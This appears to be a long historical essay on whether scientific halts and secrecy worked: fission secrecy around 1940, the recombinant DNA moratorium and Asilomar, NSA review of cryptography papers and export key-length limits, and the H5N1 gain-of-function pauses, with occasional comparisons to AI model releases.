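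The usual evidence that the embargo mattered concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got a very low figure, 3.0 millibarns. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, eventually persuaded him to keep it secret.

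In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg put carbon's neutron absorption cross-section at 7.5 millibarns, and Bothe concluded that graphite would not work as a moderator. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects, gives the conventional account that his mistaken measurement led the Germans to drop graphite. They came to depend on heavy water from Norway. Weart inferred that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

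Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reexamined the German reports and concluded instead that Bothe's graphite was unsuitable. It contained enough boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, to make it about twice as impure as the worst graphite Fermi's team considered. A colleague, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed to the boron within months. In February 1942 the German army acknowledged the impurity but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of coke even for steel.

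Fermi's number was also not entirely new, since Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3 millibarns on theoretical grounds in 1939. Fermi probably reached the same value through an error in his method. If Fermi had published, the Germans would have had a reason to trust Heisenberg over Bothe and to look harder for clean graphite, but they would still have had to find some. This weakens the claim for Germany but doesn't settle it for British and Soviet scientists, who according to Weart also neglected carbon.

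The silence was also a clue to secret research. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had observed that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, searched foreign journals for work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found nothing from England, America or Germany from the previous two years. He inferred that all three must be working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

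Flerov's inference is a problem for anyone who plans to stop publishing in a busy field, since others may notice the silence. The embargo was not the only cause of that silence, though. War work soon absorbed most American physicists and left Breit's committee with almost no papers to read. Open publication had also alerted the Soviet Union. Maslov urged military work on uranium in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (February 1941), citing research papers "most of them published abroad".

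### Seven months without certain experiments

The physicists kept experimenting and hid their results, while the geneticists of 1974 published their methods and stopped doing certain experiments. Because those methods were already in print, the geneticists' halt could work only if every capable laboratory joined it.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, usually so that bacteria will copy it. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the alarm to 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student of Paul Berg at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching a summer course she attended, told Berg that the experiment had to stop, and Mertz gave it up. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen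 and Herbert Boyer to make bacteria copy frog DNA. Their success suggested that bacteria might also copy a great many other genes, including dangerous ones.

On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, Cohen and Boyer among them, published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

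- **Resistance and toxins:** giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or for toxins that such strains did not already carry, including new combinations of resistance not found in nature.
- **Animal viruses:** joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

They asked that nobody "lightly" undertake work with other animal DNA, such as Morrow's, but did not ask for a halt to it. They called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

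The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records protests from many scientists but describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Berg's committee had set up no means of checking, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Some Europeans suspected the Americans' motives. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Swiss biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague complain of a "closed shop" in which Americans would keep exploring their first results while a moratorium kept everyone else out. Stanford did press ahead with patenting during the halt, applying in November 1974 for a patent on the basic technique in the names of Cohen and Boyer.

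The promised meeting took place at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, including 21 journalists. The scientists attended by invitation and voted by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume under suitable precautions.

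*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) replaced the two banned categories with four levels of containment, matched to types of experiment. The levels ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with air locks and showers. Scientists could now join animal-virus DNA to bacterial DNA in a moderate-risk laboratory, provided they used bacteria that could barely grow outside it. A few experiments remained off limits, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

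### From a halt to rules, and from rules to fewer rules

The NIH issued guidelines in June 1976 that covered only the research it funded, which left out private companies. Researchers were soon racing to clone the gene for insulin, which put the guidelines under pressure. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. Yi reports that the laboratory discovered the breach in February, kept studying the clones, and only later destroyed them. The 1974 moratorium had never faced this kind of pressure. It covered two types of experiment and lasted seven months, whereas the guidelines restricted several ambitious teams for years as they pursued a valuable drug.

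They also faced competition from abroad. In November 1977 advisers to the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading researchers, called for much weaker containment. France then approved a virus experiment in a moderate-risk laboratory, while the Americans allowed it only under the strictest conditions. An EMBO official told an NIH hearing that the American rules were too strict. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978 and suggested the burden of proof should now fall on those who wanted special precautions.

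The evidence largely supported the relaxation, though some of it came afterwards. By 1977 most specialists thought the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was safe. EMBO also ran its own test, in which researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into recombinant molecules and measured how well these infected mouse cells. None was as infective as the virus's own DNA. But EMBO's advisers discussed those results in February 1980, more than a year after the NIH changed its rules.

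Critics of Asilomar have two main complaints. One is that the organisers defined the problem too narrowly. David Baltimore opened the meeting by setting aside military uses and the genetic engineering of humans, and the organisers did not invite the biologist Ethan Signer, who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research. The other complaint is that the researchers had a conflict of interest. Many of them wanted to do the experiments whose risks they were assessing, and the NIH guidelines later followed advice from largely the same experts.

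The narrow scope is defensible because an outsider could tell whether a laboratory had joined virus DNA to a bacterial plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, but could not have checked compliance with a moratorium on socially harmful genetics. The conflict of interest is harder to excuse, because the same small community decided which experiments to stop and when to resume them.

### Why some of these halts held

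The physicists' two attempts came out so differently that they need separate columns.

| Test | Fission, spring 1939 | Fission, from June 1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | Loosely: results that might help to make a bomb | Case by case, in private | Yes: two named types of experiment |
| Recognised | By Szilard, but Joliot thought a bomb remote | Yes, after the neptunium paper | Yes, before the experiments |
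| Honoured | No | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone reported |
| Effective | No | Doubtful for graphite, uncertain for plutonium | Gave time to write rules; the hazard now looks small |

Both fields had few laboratories, which made agreement possible but did not guarantee it. In 1939 only two teams had to agree, and they failed. By 1940 more American physicists were working on fission, yet secrecy was easier to organise because nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. Breit had to persuade a handful of editors instead of every physicist. A company that posts its own model weights does not need an editor's approval. No single body controlled the geneticists' experiments, but the NIH paid for much of the American work, which gave its later guidelines some force.

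Physicists who had rejected arguments for secrecy accepted it because of the war. Fermi had answered Szilard's first plea for secrecy with "Nuts!", and Lawrence agreed only as France fell. Geneticists faced no enemy waiting to use recombinant DNA, so Berg's committee had to ask for much less.

Physicists could also expect to recover most of the credit they gave up, because the journals printed their papers after the war with the original dates. The geneticists had no comparable protection. Morrow was first author of the paper on the frog experiment, but he learned that Stanford's patent application did not name him as an inventor, and he refused to sign away his claim.

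The geneticists had to halt only briefly. A researcher who puts off an experiment until a meeting next winter loses little, and rivals can believe that he will wait. Berg's committee had asked for a pause until someone had "better evaluated" the hazards or found adequate ways to contain them. But when the halt ended in February 1975, nobody had measured the hazards, and scientists at Asilomar were still sketching designs for the safer bacteria their containment plan relied on.

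## Did controls on cryptography stop its spread?

The physicists of 1940 and the geneticists of 1974 proposed their own halts. In cryptography, the science of codes, an American intelligence agency asked researchers to hold back, but many of them believed publishing would do more good than harm. The agency first tried persuasion. The government also used export law, which was more effective for a time.

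### Why the government guarded codes

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a modern system the key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. The scrambling method is often public, so an eavesdropper who finds no flaw in it has to try one key after another. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. Encryption is strong if trying the keys would take too long to be practical for any eavesdropper.

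Until the 1970s, two people had to agree on a secret key before they could write to each other in code. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which removes that step. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised the best-known version, RSA, the following year. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key private to unlock it. This lets strangers communicate securely over a tapped line, which internet commerce depends on.

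The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign governments' communications and protects those of the United States. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes what the NSA feared from open research. Foreign governments might adopt codes the NSA could not break, notice weaknesses in their existing codes, or learn how to attack American ones. The last danger was serious because coding machines stay in service for decades. In 1982 the United States still used some from soon after the Second World War.

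After that war almost all the customers for encryption were governments and armies, so American export law treated it as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that an exporter needed a separate licence for each product and customer, and that officials could refuse one even if the buyer could easily get similar equipment elsewhere. Munitions law therefore ignored marginal risk. The rules for goods with both civilian and military uses did take foreign suppliers into account, but the government kept encryption under the stricter munitions rules long after banks and computer companies needed it. Diffie was a leading opponent of the controls, so his judgement of them is not neutral.

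### Review by invitation

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium on information theory. He warned that publishing papers on cryptography might break the laws against arms trafficking. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

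Hellman was due to present work at the symposium with two students, and he consulted Stanford's lawyer. The lawyer thought publication was legal but could not be sure that a court would agree. He warned that Stanford could not pay the fine if Hellman lost, and added, "we can't go to jail for you" (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). That October, Hellman gave the students' talks for them while the students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, stood on stage. The government took no action. The following May, Justice Department lawyers advised that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required researchers to get permission before disclosing their own ideas. Pierce (1984) notes in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that this opinion was internal and bound nobody.

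Admiral Bobby Ray Inman had become director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter. He was puzzled that academics cared about encryption, because the only buyers he knew of, apart from governments, were drug dealers. He went to California to ask them, and they told him that businesses were linking their computers and would need protection that the government was not going to provide. Inman still worried about foreign governments. He first sought a law modelled on the one restricting information about nuclear weapons, but found no support. In 1979 he put the NSA's case to the public, and at his request the American Council on Education, a university association, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group.

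The group had nine members, including mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 it recommended that authors send manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The NSA would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or accept the result.

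One member, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, dissented. He thought voluntary review could lead to compulsory review, and he had some reason to think so. In 1978 the Patent Office had ordered him not to disclose an encryption device he had invented, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, though it withdrew the order within months.

The NSA challenged few papers under the new system. It saw security problems in two of the first 46, and the authors resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, an Office of Technology Assessment report to Congress, says that about 200 papers had been submitted by 1984. The NSA challenged nine of them, of which authors modified six and withdrew three.

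Researchers appear to have submitted a large share of their papers for review. Wallerstein put the whole field at fewer than 100 papers a year, so the 200 submissions by 1984 would be roughly half of the output since 1981, or more. Pierce declared the system a failure, citing a claim that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it, but that claim came from a book published in 1982, when the system had barely begun. Sources disagree about how long the review lasted. Inman recalled that it fell apart after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied, while the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect. Perhaps the procedure formally remained in place after most authors had stopped using it.

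Even full participation would have come too late for the most important ideas. The NSA worried most that a "blockbuster" paper might be published, but by 1981 two already had been. *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

The review also could not stop one person who disagreed with it from releasing a paper. In 1989 Merkle, by then at Xerox, wrote a paper on fast encryption in software. Markoff (1989) reports in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that Xerox executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish it, and that the company held it back. A colleague Merkle had asked for comments gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. Merkle objected but could not get it back. This is an unusual case of the unilateralist's curse, because the person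 who published the paper had not written it.

### Forty bits

The government had more control over products than over papers, and at first it used that control mainly to keep keys short. In the 1970s the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for government and business use, from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. In 1979 Inman publicly called the charge that the NSA weakened DES "totally false", but later said that the aim was to protect companies from their competitors but not from a country determined to break the code.

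This kind of bargain became a general rule in export law. Under a 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security, companies could export products with little delay if the products used approved ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. Stronger products usually needed a munitions licence. Anyone could check the key length, so the 40-bit limit was about as precise a danger threshold as a government could write.

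The 40-bit limit on keys was a poor boundary from the start. A personal computer of 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month, so such keys were useless for a business plan that had to stay secret for years. Yet even weak encryption would have hampered the NSA if enough people had used it, because the agency's equipment had only a fraction of a second to select a message for recording, too little time to break the encryption first. Key length also didn't separate military users from civilians, because a bank moving a billion dollars needs the same protection as a general.

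The limit then allowed less protection as computers got faster. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, a key of fixed length loses one bit's worth of protection in that time. A key that took a month to break in 1992 would have taken about two days by 1998, after four doublings. The limit would have had to rise from 40 to 44 bits just to preserve the protection of 1992.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, and the table applies that speed to other key lengths.

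| Key length | Time to try every key | Treatment under export rules |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12 seconds | Quick approval from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 9 days | Much freer export from September 1998 |
| 64 bits | 6.5 years | Limit for uncontrolled mass-market products in a 33-nation agreement of 1998 |
| 128 bits | About 10²⁰ years | Largely free in retail products from January 2000 |

The government relaxed its limit to 56 bits two months after a small group had publicly broken a 56-bit key. By then customers wanted 128 bits, which took no more computing power to run. Diffie and Landau call the change "too little, too late".

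A schedule written into the 1992 rule, adding one bit to the permitted key length every 18 months, would have spared officials some of this embarrassment. It would also have shown a limit to the advice that a believable threshold should be slow to change. A fixed number is easy to check, but if it stands for something that changes, such as the cost of an attack, its author must also say in advance how the number will change, or every revision will look like a retreat. Still, the schedule would have taken too long to reach 128 bits to be useful. Customers wanted protection from every eavesdropper, including the NSA, which needed to keep its access.

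### A program and a lawsuit

In 1991, Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program he had written. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government did not try to stop the book, and in 1996 it dropped the investigation without giving a reason.

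A traveller could therefore legally carry the code abroad on paper but not on a disk. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm online, and he argued that making him get an export licence first violated his right to free speech. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district court agreed in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals court ruled for him in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government issued new rules and asked the court to declare the case moot, which it did. The question of whether export law can restrict published code never reached the Supreme Court.

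The government also loosened its controls in other ways. In 1996 it moved most encryption from the State Department's munitions controls to the Commerce Department, although the officials who handled licences moved too. The government then offered companies two years of freer DES exports if they promised to build products that would let the authorities recover a user's key, but it abandoned this arrangement before the two years were up. In 1999, with a bill to loosen the controls on its way to the House floor, Vice President Al Gore announced that export rules would largely stop depending on key length.

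The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Retail products needed only one review, which the government was supposed to finish within 30 days. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online simply by notifying the Commerce Department. Diffie and Landau point out that by changing the regulations itself, the administration avoided a new law that would have restricted it, and could still tighten the rules later.

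Releasing PGP was more like releasing open model weights than publishing a paper is, because users only had to run the software. Readers of Diffie and Hellman's article still had to build something, which took most companies many years.

### Someone else had already found it

Secrecy about public-key methods would probably have failed even if the Stanford researchers had obeyed Meyer. At GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, James Ellis had proposed the idea by 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found the method that Diffie and Hellman would publish. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997.

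The American researchers knew nothing of this work. The NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, yet according to an internal history, the agency regarded their technique as classified. Its secrecy rules could bind its staff but not outsiders who had the same idea. In terms of the earlier model, the chance that someone else would soon publish an equivalent (q) was high.

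British secrecy did delay the idea's spread, however. Ellis had it about six years before Diffie and Hellman published, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies could use it in the meantime. Such a delay may be worth having. But GCHQ achieved it by silencing a few employees who had already agreed to keep secrets, and Inman could not do the same with mathematicians outside government.

### Weak keys outlast the rule

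Export limits also weakened encryption for Americans, whom they were never meant to affect. American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad. Selling two versions of a product was expensive and made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was worse, so many companies gave everyone the weaker encryption.

Some companies did support both strong and weak encryption. In the 1990s Netscape sold a web browser with strong encryption at home and one with weak encryption abroad, and its protocol for secure web connections included "export-grade" ciphers so that both versions could work with the same sites. These ciphers relied on 512-bit public keys, which were weak because public keys must be much longer than ordinary (symmetric) keys to be equally strong. Diffie and Landau equate a 64-bit ordinary key with a public key of about 650 bits.

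Browsers and servers still supported the export-grade ciphers long after the export limits ended, which left their users open to attack. In 2015 researchers announced two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that depended on these ciphers. An attacker who controlled the connection between a browser and a website could make both use an export-grade key, then break it and read or alter the traffic. FREAK worked against RSA, and Logjam against Diffie-Hellman key exchange. By then anyone could break a 512-bit RSA key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing.

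This harm came from approving a deliberately weakened version, which programmers then built into other software. Withholding a dangerous product entirely would not have caused it.

### How much delay the controls bought

Defenders of the controls can reply that even a temporary barrier is worth having. Diffie and Landau, who criticize the policy, grant that it "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years. Even in 2000, long after the key ideas were public, encryption protected only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications.

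The NSA denied that it was holding American companies back. *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) made public written answers in which the agency said it approved over 90% of the encryption exports referred to it and knew of no American firm that the export rules had kept from using encryption in the United States. But the approval rate leaves out products that companies weakened or abandoned because they expected a refusal, so the rules could still have been a very strong deterrent.

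The controls were only partly responsible for the delay, though. Diffie and Landau concede that companies would have paid to make two versions if enough Americans had wanted the stronger one. Encryption was also hard to install, and of little use until other people had it. Inman remembered the period similarly: "You had a supply but no demand for it." Export law mattered most in the 1990s, when demand appeared, and the controls lasted less than ten years after that.

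The two stages fare quite differently on the four tests. Voluntary review had no specified danger threshold. When Hellman asked the NSA which areas of research to avoid, its staff would not tell him, presumably because the answer itself would have revealed something sensitive. The NSA also did not reliably recognise dangerous work in advance. It approved the grant application that led to RSA because the wording was so general that its reviewers, according to the internal history, "did not spot the threat". Authors mostly honoured the NSA's requests, but these were few and easy to meet. The review had little visible effect on the spread of cryptography.

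The 40-bit limit, by contrast, was exact, and officials could tell from a product's manual whether it exceeded the limit. Large companies complied because they could lose their export licences, but Zimmermann gave his program away and had no such business to lose. The limit was effective against packaged commercial software but nearly useless against free code. As open-source software spread in the 1990s, the government lost control even of some products exported without strong encryption, because programmers abroad could add it to an American operating system themselves.

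### Did the feared harm arrive?

By Inman's account, foreign governments adopted the new methods more slowly than the NSA had projected, and the damage to intelligence was less dramatic than he had feared. People who used strong encryption often made mistakes that let the NSA read their messages. In a 2005 revision of their paper, Diffie and Landau add that nothing suggested encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001. When a senator called for new controls a few weeks after the attacks, neither the administration nor his colleagues joined him.

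This evidence is limited because agencies don't publish lists of the messages they failed to read, so outsiders have to take Inman's word for it. If the controls slowed the uptake of encryption, they may also be part of the reason the consequences in the 1980s were mild. Police forces have complained about phones and messages they cannot open ever since the controls were lifted, though the harm did not arrive all at once.

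Even so, the line seems to have been drawn in the wrong place as well as crossed. The NSA judged the danger by how much its own eavesdropping would suffer, and gave too little weight to what everyone else would lose without protection. In 1996 a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Inman himself came to much the same view. Citing the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter, he said that if he had the decision again he would ask how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect such information.

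Nobody could be sure of this in 1977, and if the NSA had been right, Hellman could not have taken his papers back. He has since said that he did not really try to weigh the two sides. During the dispute, he thought, "Forget about what's right," and told himself that he had hold of something powerful and would never again have so much effect on the world.

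## Did the pauses on gain-of-function research hold?

In late 2011 a panel of American advisers feared that a paper on influenza might help someone start a pandemic, much as the NSA had feared what foreign governments might learn from a paper on codes. The US government had paid for the influenza experiments.

Gain-of-function research, in the broad sense, changes an organism so that it acquires a new property or a stronger one. Most of it is uncontroversial. The disputed kind makes a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts, and virologists usually do it to learn how a natural outbreak might develop. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how the term's double meaning confused policy for a decade. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the NIH had funded gain-of-function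 research in Wuhan, China, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the agency's infectious disease institute, denied it. In Epstein's reading, Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only work that required special review.

### Two papers and a board

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. He called this "very bad news", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, who had reached a similar result by a different method, submitted his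 to *Nature*.

The manuscripts went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government on research that others might misuse. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the vote was unanimous. The board could not enforce the recommendation, and *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after submission.

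The board had wanted to catch such work much earlier, and in 2007 it proposed a framework for reviewing risky research. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that the board was still waiting for an official response when the two manuscripts arrived. By then the experiments were over and the main finding was public.

Redaction also required a system for getting the missing details to people who needed them, such as health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on". Twenty-two scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication at the end of a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012. The American government then asked the board to look at revised manuscripts.

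On 30 March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives each side's reasons. The majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought that Fouchier's mutations did, and that his data were "immediately and directly enabling" for someone who wanted to misuse them.

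Eighteen experts read the same finished manuscript, questioned its author and still disagreed about whether it described a dangerous virus. They agreed that a secure way to share sensitive findings was badly needed. That makes Berns's explanation for the reversal at least as convincing as the official one, that the work looked less dangerous than before. Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, complained in a letter reported by CTV News that the agenda had not allowed "a balanced reconsideration", and that the board had only put off its next confrontation with Fouchier.

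*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### A licence to publish

The Dutch government, unlike the board, claimed a legal power to stop the paper. It told Fouchier he needed a licence to send the manuscript to an American journal, because doing so would export sensitive technology under European rules on dual-use goods. Fouchier first said he would publish without one, then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012.

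Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court on principle. In 2013 a district court ruled for the government, holding that the exemption for basic research did not cover the paper. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding the underlying question, because Erasmus already had its licence and had nothing to gain from a decision. The American case over Daniel Bernstein's encryption code had ended in much the same way. European governments may therefore still be able to require licences for papers of this kind, but in the best-known case the requirement only delayed publication.

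### Sixty days that became a year

In January 2012, while the board's first recommendation still stood, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would not do research that produced H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, or experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They defended their work as safe and important, and described the pause as time to find solutions.

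They extended it, and it lasted a year. No breach came to light, though, as in 1974, nobody had the job of checking.

The moratorium covered new experiments but not publication, so both disputed papers came out while it was in force. Fouchier and Kawaoka gave up some time but kept the credit for what they had already done. They and their colleagues also decided when to resume. In January 2013 they declared the moratorium over, saying that the conditions for restarting had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. The American government did not finish its own rules until 21 February.

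The pause did produce those rules. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent, would fund an experiment likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals only if the proposal met seven criteria. Epstein considers the first the most important. It required that the virus be one that could evolve naturally. Studying such a virus could help people prepare for it, but there is little such benefit in studying a virus that would never arise outside the laboratory, and the research itself would be the main way for that virus to cause an outbreak.

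### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014, American government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an engineered virus, but they made it harder to assume that laboratories could contain one. The Cambridge Working Group urged scientists to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was essential and that researchers could do it safely.

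On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for work that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. The pause applied to every federal agency, but an agency's head could exempt projects urgently necessary for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

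Nearly half the projects were therefore exempt from the pause. The waiver may have been too generous, but the pause may also have covered work that it was never meant to stop. MERS, for example, was then infecting people in the Middle East, and researchers needed to adapt the virus to laboratory animals to test treatments.

The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, so it would end when a process was complete, not when the risk had fallen to an agreed level. The process was at least more thorough than the one before Asilomar, with two symposia, advice from the NSABB and a risk-benefit analysis by a contractor, Gryphon Scientific. HHS lifted the pause on its own funding in December 2017, after more than three years, and replaced it with case-by-case review. The pause remained in force for agencies that never set up such a review.

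The new review examined remarkably few projects. Epstein counts four by 2024:

| Submitted | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2018, two projects frozen by the pause | Approved with changes |
| 2019 | Funded only for the parts that raised no pandemic concern |
| 2024 | Refused |

*Science* reported in 2019 that the first two belonged to Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose approvals the government had not announced.

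Four projects in seven years could mean that such work is rare, or that most of it never reached the reviewers. The review was supposed to cover research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Epstein cites a survey that asked biosafety staff whether their institutions did such research, and 63 of the 361 who answered said yes. Some may have worked at the same place, and others may have misread the term. Either way, biosafety staff did not share the government's understanding of which research needed review.

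### Guessing what an experiment will produce

The phrase "reasonably anticipated" caused much of this trouble. Some virologists objected that if they could predict the properties of a new virus, they would not need to do the experiment. Epstein answers that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on a forecast, and that the only alternative is to "unreasonably anticipate" the result. He is right that a forecast is unavoidable, but the rule must also specify how likely the bad outcome has to be before it applies, which the 2014 pause did not do.

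A policy issued in May 2024 defined an outcome as reasonably anticipated if relevant experts would generally expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they thought it possible yet "highly unlikely". This leaves a good deal of room for judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experiment has a 5% chance of producing a dangerous virus. One expert might call that non-trivial and another highly unlikely. If 20 laboratories each ran such an experiment and the second expert judged them all, none would need review. The chance that at least one produced the virus would still be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

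Waiting for the result before deciding whether to stop removes the guesswork, but it makes stopping harder, as with an AI model that is already trained. By then there is a manuscript, a journal and a rival with a similar paper. In Fouchier's case, an audience in Malta had also already heard about the result.

The NIH once set a measurable threshold for stopping research. It decided that the pause did not apply to a grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but it required the researchers to stop work and notify the agency if any engineered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the unmodified strain. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth Alliance, the American group that held the grant, had not promptly reported a finding that the grant's terms required it to disclose. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018. The NIH has said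 that the viruses in this project were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have given rise to it. With an exact threshold, the NIH did not have to forecast the results, but it still depended on the grant holder to report them.

### The horsepox paper

Journals faced a different test with a paper by David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta, who had assembled horsepox, a virus believed extinct in nature, from synthetic DNA. An American drug company funded the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. Critics feared that the paper would make smallpox easier to recreate too.

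*Science* and *Nature Communications* both rejected the paper. *Science* said it offered too little new biology to justify the burden of a dual-use review, which is not quite a rejection on grounds of danger. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its own dual-use committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Evans argued that the paper added little risk. Virologists had long assumed that such work was possible, he had described his own to a World Health Organization committee in 2016, and newspapers had covered it in 2017. His critics replied that a complete, peer-reviewed account is more useful to an imitator than a news story.

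The journals could not have stopped the paper unless all of them had agreed to. A biologist in 2018 could choose among hundreds of journals or post the manuscript online, whereas most American physicists in 1940 had depended on a single editor. The unilateralist's curse applied here too, this time to editors rather than scientists. American funding rules did not apply because the laboratory was Canadian and the money was private.

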